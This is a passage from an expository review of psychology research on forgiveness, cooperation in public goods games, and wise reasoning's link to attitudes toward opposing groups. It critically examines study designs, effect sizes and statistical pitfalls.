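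This finding is easy to overstate, because the forgiven partners' aggression stayed about the same rather than rising. McNulty also did not assign anyone to forgive, and forgiving spouses may differ from others in ways that affect the result, such as having fewer friends to turn to or less money to leave with. Even if forgiveness contributes to the aggression, the aggressor is still responsible for it, and holding a grudge would be a poor way for a victim to stay safe.

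A 2008 study by McNulty, summarised in *The Doormat Effect* (Luchies, Finkel and colleagues, 2010), suggests that the effect of forgiveness depends on how often a spouse behaves badly. Among newlyweds whose spouses rarely behaved badly, the more forgiving ones stayed more satisfied over two years, but among those whose spouses often did, the more forgiving ones lost satisfaction faster.

Luchies and colleagues tested how forgiveness affects *self-respect* (seeing oneself as a principled person who deserves regard) and *self-concept clarity* (a clear and stable sense of who one is). They expected forgiveness to raise both if the offender had made amends and to lower both if not.

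Their clearest result came from 247 students who imagined that a romantic partner had told a friend their intimate secrets. In some versions of the story the partner admitted the mistake, apologised and tried hard to make up for it, and in others the partner did none of these things. The story also told students whether they had forgiven the partner. They then rated how much they would respect themselves, from 1 to 7:

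| | Forgave | Did not forgive |
|---|---|---|
| Partner made amends | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Partner made no amends | 3.34 | 4.50 |

Forgiving a partner who had made no amends lowered the students' expected self-respect by 1.16 points (*d* ≈ 0.6, *p* = .001). When the partner had made amends, forgiving raised it by 0.35 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

What people imagine feeling may only reflect their beliefs about how they should feel, so the other studies matter more than their size suggests. In one, 44 students recalled a real betrayal and took a computer test that supposedly revealed whether they had forgiven the person. The researchers made up both the test results and the information about how the person's amends compared with other people's. Among students told that the amends were weak, those who believed they had forgiven the person had a less clear sense of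 who they were (5.40 out of 9) than those who believed they had not (7.45). There was no reliable effect on self-respect.

In another study, 58 students in dating relationships answered questions every two weeks for six months. After very upsetting betrayals, those who forgave more had a clearer sense of themselves if the partner had made strong amends. If the partner had made weak amends, those who forgave more had slightly lower self-respect and a slightly less clear sense of themselves, but neither link was close to statistically significant.

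When Luchies and colleagues pooled these three studies, forgiveness after weak amends predicted lower self-respect (β = −.21) and lower clarity (β = −.25), while forgiveness after strong amends predicted higher self-respect (β = .14) and clarity (β = .17). β is a standardised slope, which can be read roughly like a correlation. The evidence for harm after weak amends comes mainly from the studies that used an imagined betrayal and false feedback. It was weakest in the only study that tracked betrayals as they happened.

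Luchies and colleagues also found some support in real marriages, following 72 newlywed couples in Ohio for about five years. Among forgiving people, self-respect fell over time if their spouse was disagreeable (*p* = .05) and tended to rise if their spouse was agreeable (*p* = .07). Among less forgiving people, the spouse's agreeableness made no clear difference. They measured self-respect with a single reverse-scored statement, "I wish I could have more respect for myself". McNulty co-wrote the paper, and these may be some of the same couples he studied in 2011, so the two findings should probably not count as independent.

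### It depends on the other person

These results are more consistent with those of Finkel et al. than they first appear. The Chicago couples initially rated their satisfaction at about 6 out of 7 on average, and their love and trust higher. Most of them presumably had partners who rarely behaved badly, and McNulty found that forgiveness helped people with such partners. Finkel, who worked on both the marital writing study and the research on self-respect, told Live Science in *Why You Should Hold A Grudge Against Your Spouse* that people often praise forgiveness without considering its downsides.

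The value of conciliation therefore depends on how the other person responds. Luchies and colleagues draw on the psychologist Michael McCullough's argument that people evolved to forgive when the relationship is worth keeping and the offender is unlikely to hurt them again. An apology followed by different behaviour is good evidence that the offender is unlikely to repeat the hurt, while accepting forgiveness and carrying on as before is evidence that they will.

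None of the research on the harms of forgiveness measured wise reasoning, so wise reasoners may notice when a partner is not sorry and adjust. Honestly trying to see a quarrel from the partner's side could reveal this. But the SWIS does not measure how the other person responded, and high scorers tend to go along more with what the other person wants. A person could score well while making the same generous offer to an unresponsive partner for years.

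Anna can reasonably make the first offer, because she loses little from a three-month trial of morning carers if Tom lets her down. If he pays for the carer and starts asking how the nights have been, she has good reason to forgive the remark on the telephone. If he agrees but never sends the money, she can still understand why, but she should stop planning around his promises. When a partner is violent, even a first offer may be too dangerous, and the other person needs to get safe before deciding whether to forgive.

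## Wise deliberation and cooperation in social dilemmas

In a *social dilemma*, each person does better by holding back, but everyone does worse if they all hold back. An example is deciding whether to pay for something that everyone can use, including those who don't pay. People in these situations often can't find out who held back and stop relying on them. Wise reasoning might help people cooperate because it gives weight to other people's interests, but thinking of any kind might also help them notice that they would do better by holding back.

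### Four players with 40 cents each

Researchers often study social dilemmas with the *public goods game*. In one common version, four strangers get 40 cents each. Without talking to the others, each player decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. Each player then has

earnings = 40 − own contribution + (2 × total contributions) / 4

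Each cent that a player contributes becomes two cents, which the four players share equally. The contributor therefore loses half a cent overall, while the other three players gain half a cent each.

| What the players do | Each full contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 80 cents | – |
| Three contribute everything, one nothing | 60 cents | 100 cents |
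| One contributes everything, three nothing | 20 cents | 60 cents |
| Nobody contributes | – | 40 cents |

A player earns 20 cents more by keeping everything than by giving everything, whatever the others do. But if all four players keep everything, each ends up with 40 cents instead of the 80 they would get if everyone gave everything. The game is *one-shot*, meaning people play it once, with strangers, so a generous player cannot earn a good reputation or a favour in return.

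### Does thinking longer make people selfish?

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, argued that deliberation makes people less cooperative. In ten studies, they found that people who decided faster gave more, and that people gave more when they had to hurry and less when they had to wait. They suggested that cooperation becomes a habit because it is usually in people's interest in daily life, where they meet again. On their account, people bring this habit into the laboratory, but with a little thought they realise that cooperating there is not in their interest.

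Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Some had to decide in under 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Those told to hurry gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than those told to wait (95 per cent confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). In the same analysis of the original experiment, those told to hurry gave 8.6 points more, but that interval also includes zero.

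The original researchers had left out everyone who broke the time limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more than the delayed group. But this excluded 65.9 per cent of the hurried group and only 7.5 per cent of the delayed group, which can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly by nature and give 30 cents, while the other half decide slowly and give 20, whatever the instructions. Both groups then average 25 cents. If researchers drop the slow half of the hurried group, that group's average rises to 30, and hurrying seems to have made people more generous.

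The analysis that includes everyone is therefore more trustworthy, though it could miss a real effect if most people who are told to hurry don't. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, designed tests to deal with missed deadlines and misunderstanding of the game, and found that time pressure increased cooperation. A larger project, reported by Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, did not find this increase. In that project, 93.6 per cent of hurried players met a 10-second limit. They gave an average of 6.31 of their 10 tokens, compared with 6.43 among those who had to wait, which was not a significant difference. With a five-second limit, hurried players gave slightly less (6.20 against 6.50, *p* = .043).

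Research on other kinds of generosity does not support the original claim either. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 22 experiments involving more than 12,000 people and found that encouraging intuition had almost no overall effect on altruism. In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) concluded from a broader meta-analysis that intuition mainly favours protecting oneself.

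Hurrying therefore probably has little effect on how much people give on average. Extra time could still make some people more generous and others less.

### The 2017 experiments

In *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017) proposed that the effect of extra thought depends on whether people reason wisely. They tested this in three online experiments on Mechanical Turk.

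In the first, 634 people played the game with 40 cents and completed an early version of the SWIS about a recent difficulty with a friend. The researchers randomly told some people to decide in under 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds, and gave the rest no instructions about time. The hurried and uninstructed groups took about equally long, so the researchers combined them and compared them with the delayed group. The effect of delay depended on people's wise-reasoning scores (*p* = .019 for the interaction):

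| | Effect of delay on giving | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Low wise reasoning (one standard deviation below average) | −8.6 points | .051 |
| High wise reasoning (one standard deviation above average) | +6.0 points | .177 |

The points appear to be percentages of the 40 cents, so low scorers gave about 3.4 cents less after a delay and high scorers about 2.4 cents more. Neither change is statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that delay affects low and high scorers differently, but does not establish that it makes low scorers give less or high scorers give more. Even the evidence for a difference depends on combining two of the three groups, because the interaction had a *p*-value of .055 when the researchers kept them separate.

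The result does hold up against the problem that undermined the earlier research. The researchers had excluded people who broke the time limits, but the interaction remained significant when they added back either those who were too slow (*p* = .015) or those who did not wait long enough (*p* = .042). Higher scorers gave more than lower scorers only in the delayed group (*p* = .002), so people who reason wisely do not seem to be more generous on impulse.

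It is less clear which part of wise reasoning matters. Grossmann and colleagues tested each component in two ways. They compared people who had to wait with everyone else, and they looked at how long people in the uninstructed group chose to take. The table gives the *p*-value for each interaction:

| Component | Instruction to wait | Time people chose to take |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | .401 | .017 |
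| Others' perspectives | .106 | .003 |
| Compromise and resolution | .093 | .012 |
| Change | .024 | .109 |
| Outsider's viewpoint | .042 | .168 |

The components that were significant in one test were not significant in the other. All the results were in the same direction, so the components may not really differ, but this table is no basis for choosing which one to teach.

The results for the uninstructed group also cast doubt on the word "sustains" in the paper's title. Among high scorers, those who took longer to decide gave significantly less than those who decided quickly (*p* = .001), although the decline was just under half as steep as among low scorers.

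### Changing how people think

The other two experiments tried to change people's reasoning. In the second, 547 people thought about the game using either "I" or their own name and third-person pronouns, and took as long as they liked to decide. People who took longer gave less if they used "I" (*p* = .0002), but decision time was not significantly related to giving among those using the third person (*p* = .13). This relationship differed significantly between the two groups (*p* = .004).

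A few very slow participants could have influenced this result. Half the participants decided within about 11 seconds, but one took more than seven minutes, and an outlier that extreme can flatten a slope. The published standard errors suggest that decision times varied much more in the third-person group, where the slope was flatter.

In the third experiment, 464 people saw a banner at the top of every page with the words "bird's-eye view" or "here and now". The researchers also told 204 of them, chosen at random, to wait at least 10 seconds. This experiment was the best test of the idea because it varied both the viewpoint and the delay at random, but the delay had no significant direct effect on giving under either banner. The positive result again came from measured decision time. People who took longer to decide gave less under "here and now" but not under "bird's-eye view" (*p* = .011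 for the interaction).

Grossmann and colleagues argue that the delay worked indirectly, because it made people take longer, and taking longer went with giving less when they saw "here and now". The first link is experimental, but the second is only a correlation. People who choose to take 40 seconds may differ in many ways from those who take five. For example, they may be more cautious, more confused or interrupted.

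In these experiments, "sustained" cooperation means only that people who thought about a single decision for half a minute gave about as much as people who thought for a few seconds. The experiments did not test whether people would keep cooperating after a disappointment.

The researchers also collected evidence about what people were thinking. In the second experiment, they asked participants what the study was about. The third-person group more often mentioned ideas such as generosity and common goals, while the first-person group more often mentioned ideas such as risk and selfishness. In the third experiment, people who listed moral considerations or used words like "we" had given more. This fits the theory, but people wrote these answers after deciding, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

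These results are also hard to reconcile with the dictator-game experiments by Gainsburg and colleagues, in which third-person thinking made people keep slightly more money. One important difference is that contributions to a public good double, while a dictator's gift doesn't grow. Someone looking at the whole group can therefore see that contributing increases the total. An observer's view may help people notice such gains without making them kinder. Nobody seems to have tested this by having the same people play both games.

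### Other explanations

Slow decisions may reflect indecision rather than careful thought. People torn between keeping and giving take longer and often settle on a middling amount. In all three 2017 experiments, slower people made less extreme choices. When Grossmann and colleagues allowed for this, the interaction with chosen decision time weakened in the first experiment (*p* = .081) but remained significant in the second (*p* = .015) and third (*p* = .007). Indecision may therefore explain part of the pattern, but probably not all.

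Another possibility is that people misunderstand the game. Isler and colleagues found in 2021 that only 44.2 per cent of people playing the usual version knew that they would earn most by contributing nothing, while 74.7 per cent knew that the group would earn most if everyone contributed everything. Someone who wrongly believes that contributing will earn them the most may look generous while trying to make money, and a few more seconds of thought may correct the mistake.

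In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) had some participants play with computers that contributed random amounts, which can help separate confusion from generosity. Giving money to computers helps nobody, so these contributions must come from something other than concern for the other players, such as confusion or habit. But confusion does not seem to explain why the large replication found no effect. The difference between hurried and delayed players was still only −0.64 points after Bouwmeester and colleagues removed about a third of the sample for failing questions about the game.

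A *self-control* account assumes, contrary to Rand and colleagues, that people's first impulse is to grab what they can and that a moment's thought helps them resist. Whether this is right may depend on whether people have to create a shared good or preserve one. Anna and Tom would have to create one if they both paid into a fund for their mother's carer, but preserve one if their mother had already put the money in an account from which either could withdraw.

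Isler and colleagues compared these situations in their 2021 experiments with 3,653 people. In one version, each of four players had 10 tokens and could contribute them to a shared pool. In the other, the pool already held 40 tokens, and each player could take out up to 10. The possible earnings were identical, but people cooperated more when they were creating the good. With the five-second limit, having to wait made people leave more in an existing pool (*d* = 0.19), as the self-control account predicts. Waiting made no difference to average contributions to a new pool, though it raised the share of people who contributed nothing from 0.8 to 4.8 per cent.

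The 2017 experiments only tested whether people would create a shared good. Thinking for longer seems to help people preserve one that already exists. Wise reasoning might help more with preserving a shared good than with creating one, or it might add nothing beyond the effect of slowing down.

People's expectations of others probably matter much more to cooperation than how long they think. Isler and colleagues found a correlation of .65 between what people contributed and what they expected their group to contribute. They classified 63 per cent of people creating a public good, and 52 per cent of those preserving one, as *conditional cooperators*, who give more when others do. People who reason wisely about their friends may have more reliable friends and may therefore expect more from strangers, so they could give more without reasoning any differently during the game.

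The newest evidence conflicts with the 2017 findings. D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, had people in Venice choose between three ways of dividing 96 points among four players. The fairest choice cost the decider six points, worth 18 euro cents. Among 525 people with recorded decision times, those who said they habitually take other people's perspectives chose less generously if they took longer. In the 2017 data, perspective-taking was associated with a weaker decline in giving over time.

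The new effect is small, with ten extra seconds of decision time associated with a drop of 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 3. The study also used a general self-description rather than a measure of reasoning about a particular conflict, and a game in which generosity transfers money without adding to the total. It again measured decision time without manipulating it. The two findings do not refute each other, but together they suggest that neither is a safe basis for advice about how long to think.

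### Cooperation over repeated rounds

In most real social dilemmas, people see what others do and then decide again. Cooperation usually falls over time in games that repeat this way. Average contributions fell from 4.93 in the first round to 3.14 in the last in the comparison group of a ten-round experiment described in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*.

Conditional cooperation can produce this decline even if nobody is completely selfish. Suppose everyone starts by giving 30 cents and then gives 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round, everyone gives about 12 cents. If wise reasoning raised the figure from 90 to 95 per cent, they would still give about 19 cents in that round. A one-shot game would not show this benefit, because everyone gives 30 cents in the first round either way.

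There are already repeated games that vary thinking time. In *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, players either had to decide in under 10 seconds or had to consider their choice carefully. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game with the same basic conflict, for ten rounds with each of ten partners, and cooperated less as they gained experience. Adding wise reasoning to a design like this would provide the missing test:

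1. At least a week before the game, ask people how they reasoned about several of their own conflicts, since one conflict gives an unreliable score.
2. Check that they understand the game, and have them play one paid round with computers to see how much they give when nobody benefits.
3. Put them in groups of four and randomly assign each whole group to think about the game in the third person or to receive no instruction about wording.
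4. Within each of these conditions, have the screen accept decisions after five seconds in half the groups and only after 30 seconds in the other half. Compare the groups as assigned, however long people actually take.
5. Play ten rounds with the same people, showing everyone's contributions after each round. Before each round, pay players a little for correctly guessing what the others will give.

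The main result would be the drop in contributions from the first round to the last. If third-person groups started higher but declined just as fast, the exercise would have made people more generous at first without sustaining cooperation. Players' guesses would show whether it had changed their expectations or their willingness to give for a given expectation.

Researchers would have to compare groups rather than individuals, because players react to one another. They would need about 200 four-person groups in each of the four conditions, or 3,200 people in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the benefit of third-person thinking between short and long thinking times. Isler and colleagues recruited slightly more people than that for their 2021 experiments.

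The last round needs a separate analysis because generosity in earlier rounds can be strategic. A player may give in round three to keep the others giving in round four, but nobody can gain that way in round ten, the last. This distinction matters because *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* describes a meta-analysis which found that deliberation reduced "pure" cooperation, but apparently not strategic cooperation.

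However, researchers should not automatically count high contributions as wise. If one player never gives anything, the other three can pay for that person for ten rounds, much as a forgiving spouse can keep tolerating a partner who makes no amends. They should therefore also record what the most generous player in each group earns, and whether that player gives less once someone is clearly taking advantage.

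## Wise reasoning and attitudes toward opposing groups

Unlike players in a public goods game, who know nothing about one another, people on opposite sides of a political or religious conflict often hold grudges. Psychologists call the group a person identifies with in a conflict the *ingroup*, and the group on the other side the *outgroup*. *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts* (Brienza, Kung and Chao, 2021) reports five surveys and two experiments on wise reasoning and feelings towards the outgroup. In the surveys, wiser reasoning was associated with better feelings towards the outgroup. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that getting people to reason more wisely improves those feelings.

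### What the attitude gap measures

Suppose Anna joins a campaign for a new care home in her town, and other residents campaign against it because it would raise their taxes. Anna disagrees with them about the home, and she may also dislike them, perhaps assuming they are selfish or avoiding them in the street. But she could disagree with them completely and still like them.

Early research on political polarization mostly concerned disagreement, as Campos and Federico (2025) explain in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*. Newer research concerns *affective polarization*, the tendency to rate one's own side favourably and the other side unfavourably. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and then subtract one rating from the other:

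gap = ingroup rating − outgroup rating

Brienza and colleagues call this gap *attitude polarization*. It does not measure what Anna thinks about care homes or taxes, and it can shrink for quite different reasons, as these invented ratings show:

| | Anna's own side | Her opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| She warms to her opponents | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| She cools towards her own side | 60 | 30 | 30 |
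| She cools towards everybody | 50 | 20 | 30 |

A researcher who reported only the gap could not tell the last three rows apart.

In interviews for the American National Election Study, the average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). People's ratings of their own party stayed fairly stable, so the gap between the two ratings grew because people liked the other party less. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025) found a different pattern across 143 elections. Ratings of people's own party tended to fall in 11 of the 12 countries, and ratings of other parties in nine. Voters in many of these countries therefore came to like parties in general less, which need not change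 the gap.

According to the *Election 2024 Report*, after the 2024 American election Democrats felt about 5 per cent colder towards their own side, while Republicans felt about 5 per cent warmer towards the other side. Both changes narrow the gap between how people feel about their own side and the other side, but only the Republican change reflects warmer feelings.

According to Good Authority, a low rating on a feeling thermometer does not necessarily mean hatred, and people who rate a party may be thinking of its leaders rather than its voters. The confusion between leaders and voters matters less for the 2021 studies, which mostly asked about groups of ordinary people, such as immigrants or Christians.

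### Five surveys

In each survey, participants considered material such as news clippings about a conflict involving their own group. They rated one or both groups and used the SWIS, the questionnaire about a specific conflict, to report how they had thought about this one.

Study 1 took place in Hong Kong in 2014, during the pro-democracy protests known as the Umbrella Movement. Forty-two students who had protested and 33 who had not rated the protesters on warmth and trust. Non-protesters who reasoned more wisely thought better of the protesters. Among students who scored one standard deviation below average on wise reasoning, non-protesters rated the protesters lower than the protesters rated themselves. Among those one standard deviation above average, the difference was not significant (*p* = .231), but with so few students the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

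Study 2, which was larger, surveyed 337 Americans in 2015, after a Black man's death in police custody led to protests in Baltimore. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the police and how strongly they identified with the protesters. Each extra point of identification was associated with about 0.49 points less warmth among people who reasoned less wisely, but only about 0.17 points less among those who reasoned more wisely. These results don't show whether people who sympathise with the protesters ought to feel warmer towards the police.

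The other three surveys used thermometers for both groups. Study 3 concerned demonstrations in Hong Kong in 2015 against the growing number of visitors from mainland China. Study 4 began just after the United States Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage that year, and asked people about "Christians" and "Gays". Study 5 repeated this comparison at a Canadian university, with the word "Homosexuals". The table gives the rise in warmth towards the outgroup for each extra point on the SWIS, which runs from 1 to 5:

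| Participants | Extra warmth towards the outgroup | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Study 3: 298 Hong Kong Chinese | 7.9 degrees | < .001 |
| Study 4: 144 Christian or conservative Americans | 7.6 degrees | .037 |
| Study 4: 99 LGBTQ or liberal Americans | 6.4 degrees | .009 |
| Study 5: 166 Christian heterosexual students | 7.5 degrees | .014 |
| Study 5: 142 lesbian, gay or bisexual students | 9.3 degrees | .007 |

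A one-point difference on the SWIS is large. In Studies 3 and 5, someone scoring one standard deviation above average would feel about 5 or 6 degrees warmer towards the outgroup than someone with an average score.

Wise reasoning had no significant link with warmth towards the ingroup in any of these samples. Wiser reasoners therefore seem to have had smaller gaps in warmth because they liked their opponents more, not because they liked their own side less. This pattern appeared on both sides of the same conflict, among majorities and minorities.

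When the researchers pooled the four surveys other than Study 2, wise reasoning correlated with positivity towards the outgroup at *r* = .21 (*N* = 1,218; 95 per cent confidence interval .15 to .27). This correlation accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in positivity. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of people who reason more wisely than average also like the outgroup more than average, compared with 43 per cent of those who reason less wisely. It is unclear why the total is 1,218, since the samples the article lists for these surveys add up to only 924.

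The pooled gap between the groups was *d* = 1.24 among people who reasoned less wisely and 0.67 among those who reasoned more wisely. Brienza and colleagues report significant polarization only among the less wise reasoners, which overstates the contrast. A gap of 0.67 is fairly large, and it was not significant (*p* = .080) because the estimate was imprecise. In Study 4, LGBTQ and liberal participants who reasoned more wisely still strongly preferred their own side (ηp² = .51, compared with .68 among those who reasoned less wisely).

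The surveys cannot show that wise reasoning causes people to like the outgroup. A Christian with gay friends may feel warmer towards gay people and also find it easier to see their side of an argument. The SWIS also overlaps with what it is supposed to predict. One item is whether people "thought about the things both parties might have in common", and people who already like the outgroup would probably say yes.

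### Is perspective-taking enough?

Study 5 tested whether wise reasoning helps only because it includes perspective-taking, which would make its other components unnecessary. The researchers also measured people's general tendency to take others' perspectives, their *empathic concern* (how readily they feel for others) and their *need for closure* (how much they want definite answers). Wise reasoning was still linked to a smaller gap when they controlled for all three.

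Perspective-taking by itself had different links in the two groups:

| | Christian heterosexual students | Lesbian, gay or bisexual students |
|---|---|---|
| Wise reasoning | Warmer to the outgroup | Warmer to the outgroup |
| Perspective-taking | Warmer to the outgroup (*p* = .047) | Warmer to the ingroup only (*p* = .001) |
| Empathic concern | Warmer to both groups | Slightly warmer to the ingroup (*p* = .055) |

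Need for closure had no reliable link with warmth in either group. Brienza and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking can widen the gap among minorities. They cite earlier research in which it improved a dominant group's attitudes towards a disadvantaged group, but didn't improve the disadvantaged group's attitudes towards the dominant one. For example, a gay student who tries hard to see how conservative Christians view same-sex marriage may find the view hurtful.

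In both samples, people who took other perspectives felt warmer towards gay people. This could also mean that perspective-taking goes with sympathy for whichever group is worse off, rather than with loyalty to one's own side or openness to the other. If so, perspective-taking had the same effect in both groups but narrowed the gap only for the majority.

The comparison was also unfair to perspective-taking. The perspective-taking questionnaire asked people what they are generally like, while the SWIS asked how they had just thought about this particular conflict. Specific questions usually predict specific attitudes better than general ones do. A fairer test would randomly assign people either to take the other side's perspective on the conflict or to do a full wise-reasoning exercise, but neither experiment in the 2021 paper did this.

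### An exercise about immigration

For Study 6, in 2018, the researchers recruited 776 white citizens of Britain and the United States. They randomly assigned 363 to a wise-reasoning exercise and 413 to a control group that did no exercise. People in the exercise group learned that some people understand social issues better from an outside perspective. They considered four questions while reading a news article, then wrote answers to them. Anna's version would have been:

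1. How might Anna's perspective on this situation be different from other people's?
2. How does Anna think the situation might change through time?
3. What are the uncertainties for Anna surrounding this situation?
4. How does Anna think people could work together towards arrangements that make all parties happy?

People who did the exercise reported wiser reasoning, averaging 3.52 on the SWIS compared with 3.18 in the control group (*d* ≈ 0.4). This is a weak check because SWIS scores are based on whether people say they did the things the exercise had just told them to do.

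The gap between warmth towards fellow citizens and warmth towards immigrants was significantly smaller in the exercise group (*p* = .030), but the effect was small (ηp² = .01). The gap shrank by about 4 degrees, based on the published confidence intervals. People in the exercise group felt about 2.5 degrees warmer towards immigrants (*p* = .126) and about 1.5 degrees cooler towards fellow citizens (*p* = .204), though neither difference was significant by itself. Over a third of the estimated change therefore came from cooler feelings towards fellow citizens. The experiment provides some evidence that the exercise reduces the gap, but does not establish that it makes people like immigrants more.

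The researchers also measured four things that matter more in practice than a thermometer rating:

- How willing people were to meet someone with very different opinions about immigration.
- How far they supported hostile policies, such as keeping immigrants out of shared schools and hospitals.
- Whether they left an email address to hear about volunteering for charities that help immigrants.
- Whether they gave any of a 50-cent (or 50-pence) bonus to such a charity, and how much.

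The exercise had no robust effect on any of these. People who had done it were marginally less likely to sign up for news about volunteering, which was the nearest thing to an effect but in the wrong direction.

### Why indirect effects do not fill the hole

Brienza and colleagues then looked for *indirect effects*, meaning effects of the exercise that work through a smaller gap. They found indirect effects on whether people donated and how much, and an indirect reduction in support for hostile policies. When they controlled for country and political orientation, they found no indirect effects on volunteering or willingness to meet.

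An indirect effect is the product of two numbers:

indirect effect = (effect of the exercise on the gap) × (link between the gap and donations)

Suppose the exercise narrows the gap by 4 degrees, and people give 0.1 cents more for every degree by which their gap is smaller. The indirect effect is then 0.4 cents. But the exercise may also affect donations in other ways:

overall effect = indirect effect + effect through everything else

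If both groups gave the same amount on average, the overall effect is zero, so the effect through everything else must be −0.4 cents. Perhaps writing four answers made people feel they had already done enough. Whatever the reason, a charity that used the exercise would not raise more money.

The analysis is still legitimate. An older procedure required researchers to find an overall effect before they looked for an indirect one, but *Traditional Approach*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, explains that an indirect effect can exist without an overall effect, for example when two effects cancel. A real overall effect may also be too small for an experiment to detect. In either case, finding that the exercise could increase donations through one route does not show that it increased donations overall.

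The second number in the product is also a problem, because the researchers randomly assigned the exercise but not how much people liked immigrants. Someone with an immigrant husband may have a smaller gap and also give more money, but narrowing a stranger's gap by 4 degrees would not necessarily make the stranger give more. The third cooperation experiment by Grossmann and colleagues had the same weakness. In *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues (2022) warn that psychologists who use such models may draw conclusions that rest on unrealistic assumptions.

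Campos and Federico report little evidence that the thermometer gap between political parties affects people's commitment to democratic norms. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes among Americans, found that support for some violations of these norms was highest among the most polarized people, while support for others was highest among the least polarized. Charitable giving differs from support for democratic norms, but a smaller gap clearly does not improve every other outcome.

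A summary from UQ Business School, where Brienza works, states that wise reasoning can encourage "charitable helping or volunteering". The indirect effects give limited support to the claim about charitable helping, but the volunteering result tended in the opposite direction.

### A stricter test during the pandemic

The control group in Study 6 did no exercise, so any kind of thinking, not just wise reasoning, might have reduced bias. The researchers added a second control group in Study 7, in 2020, to address this. They also preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. It concerned white Americans' attitudes towards Chinese citizens and Asian Americans when COVID-19 had increased hostility towards both.

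Of the 903 people recruited, 791 met the criteria. After reading a news article, 238 of them did a wise-reasoning exercise, with questions about who was affected, how the situation might change and how different parties could work together. Another 271, the "active control" group, gave their stance on the situation and three reasons for it. The remaining 282 wrote nothing. Here are the average ratings out of 100:

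| Group | Ingroup | Outgroup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise-reasoning exercise | 69.5 | 66.5 | 3.0 |
| Both control groups combined | 68.1 | 62.9 | 5.2 |
| Stance and reasons | 68.6 | 63.2 | 5.4 |
| No writing | 67.7 | 62.6 | 5.1 |

The gap was about 2.2 degrees smaller after the exercise, but this difference was not significant (*p* = .165). The researchers had predicted a smaller gap, so they also reported a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction and halves the *p*-value. That result was not significant either (*p* = .083). By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a gap about 1 degree wider to one about 5 degrees narrower.

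People who did the exercise in Study 7 felt 3.6 degrees warmer towards Chinese and Asian people than the combined control groups did (*p* = .011, *d* ≈ 0.2). They also felt 1.4 degrees warmer towards their own group, which was not a significant difference but kept the gap from shrinking as much. Study 7 therefore found no clearly smaller gap, and its main prediction failed. It is still more encouraging than Study 6 if the aim is for people to like their opponents more, because Study 6 found a smaller gap but no clear increase in warmth towards the outgroup.

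The results supported a second preregistered prediction, that the exercise would weaken the link between conservatism and wider gaps. Each step towards the conservative end of the political scale was associated with a gap about 6.2 degrees wider in the control groups, but only about 4.3 degrees wider after the exercise (*p* = .029). Most of the difference came from attitudes towards the outgroup. More conservative participants felt colder towards Chinese and Asian people in the control groups, but conservatism had no significant link with these feelings after the exercise. The exercise may therefore have mainly helped the people with the most room to change.

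In an exploratory analysis of the written answers, people who did the wise-reasoning exercise used fewer words such as "they" than those who gave their stance and reasons, and people who used fewer of these words had smaller gaps. Brienza and colleagues suggest that the exercise counters the habit of thinking about the outgroup as "them". People who used longer words also had smaller gaps, but this is harder to interpret because the exercise itself contained words like "perspectives" and "arrangements", which people may have simply repeated.

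Participants in Study 7 rated the outgroup above 60 on average, in the favourable half of the scale, whereas Americans interviewed in 2024 gave the opposite political party 26. The exercise may work differently on people who really dislike their opponents. Both experiments also had fewer people in the exercise group than in any control group by the end. This may be chance, but if people with little patience for the subject were more likely to give up halfway through the questions, the exercise would look more effective than it was. The researchers measured attitudes in the same session as the exercise, so they could not tell how long any change lasts.

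### Balanced, but not indifferent?

Brienza and colleagues argue that wise reasoners take a "balanced—yet not indifferent" approach, unlike people whose attitudes toward two groups differ little because they care about neither. They point out that wise reasoners' attitudes tend to be moderately positive and can lead to action, such as donating to help minorities.

The ratings support the first point. People who did the exercise in Study 7 rated both groups well above the neutral 50, and in Studies 3 to 5 wiser reasoners were no less fond of their own side. The second point is weaker because it depends on the indirect effects. The researchers also did not measure whether wise reasoners would still join a protest, give money to their side's cause or vote for it. If Anna came to think better of the people who oppose the care home, her thermometer ratings would be the same whether she campaigned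 just as hard for it or stopped going to meetings.

### Later research

In *Bridging Social Divides*, Yang, Kung and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on wise reasoning and relations between groups. They argue that wise reasoning promotes cooperation, reduces affective polarization and encourages respectful discussion. Three of the four reviewers also wrote the 2021 paper, so their conclusion is not an independent judgment of it.

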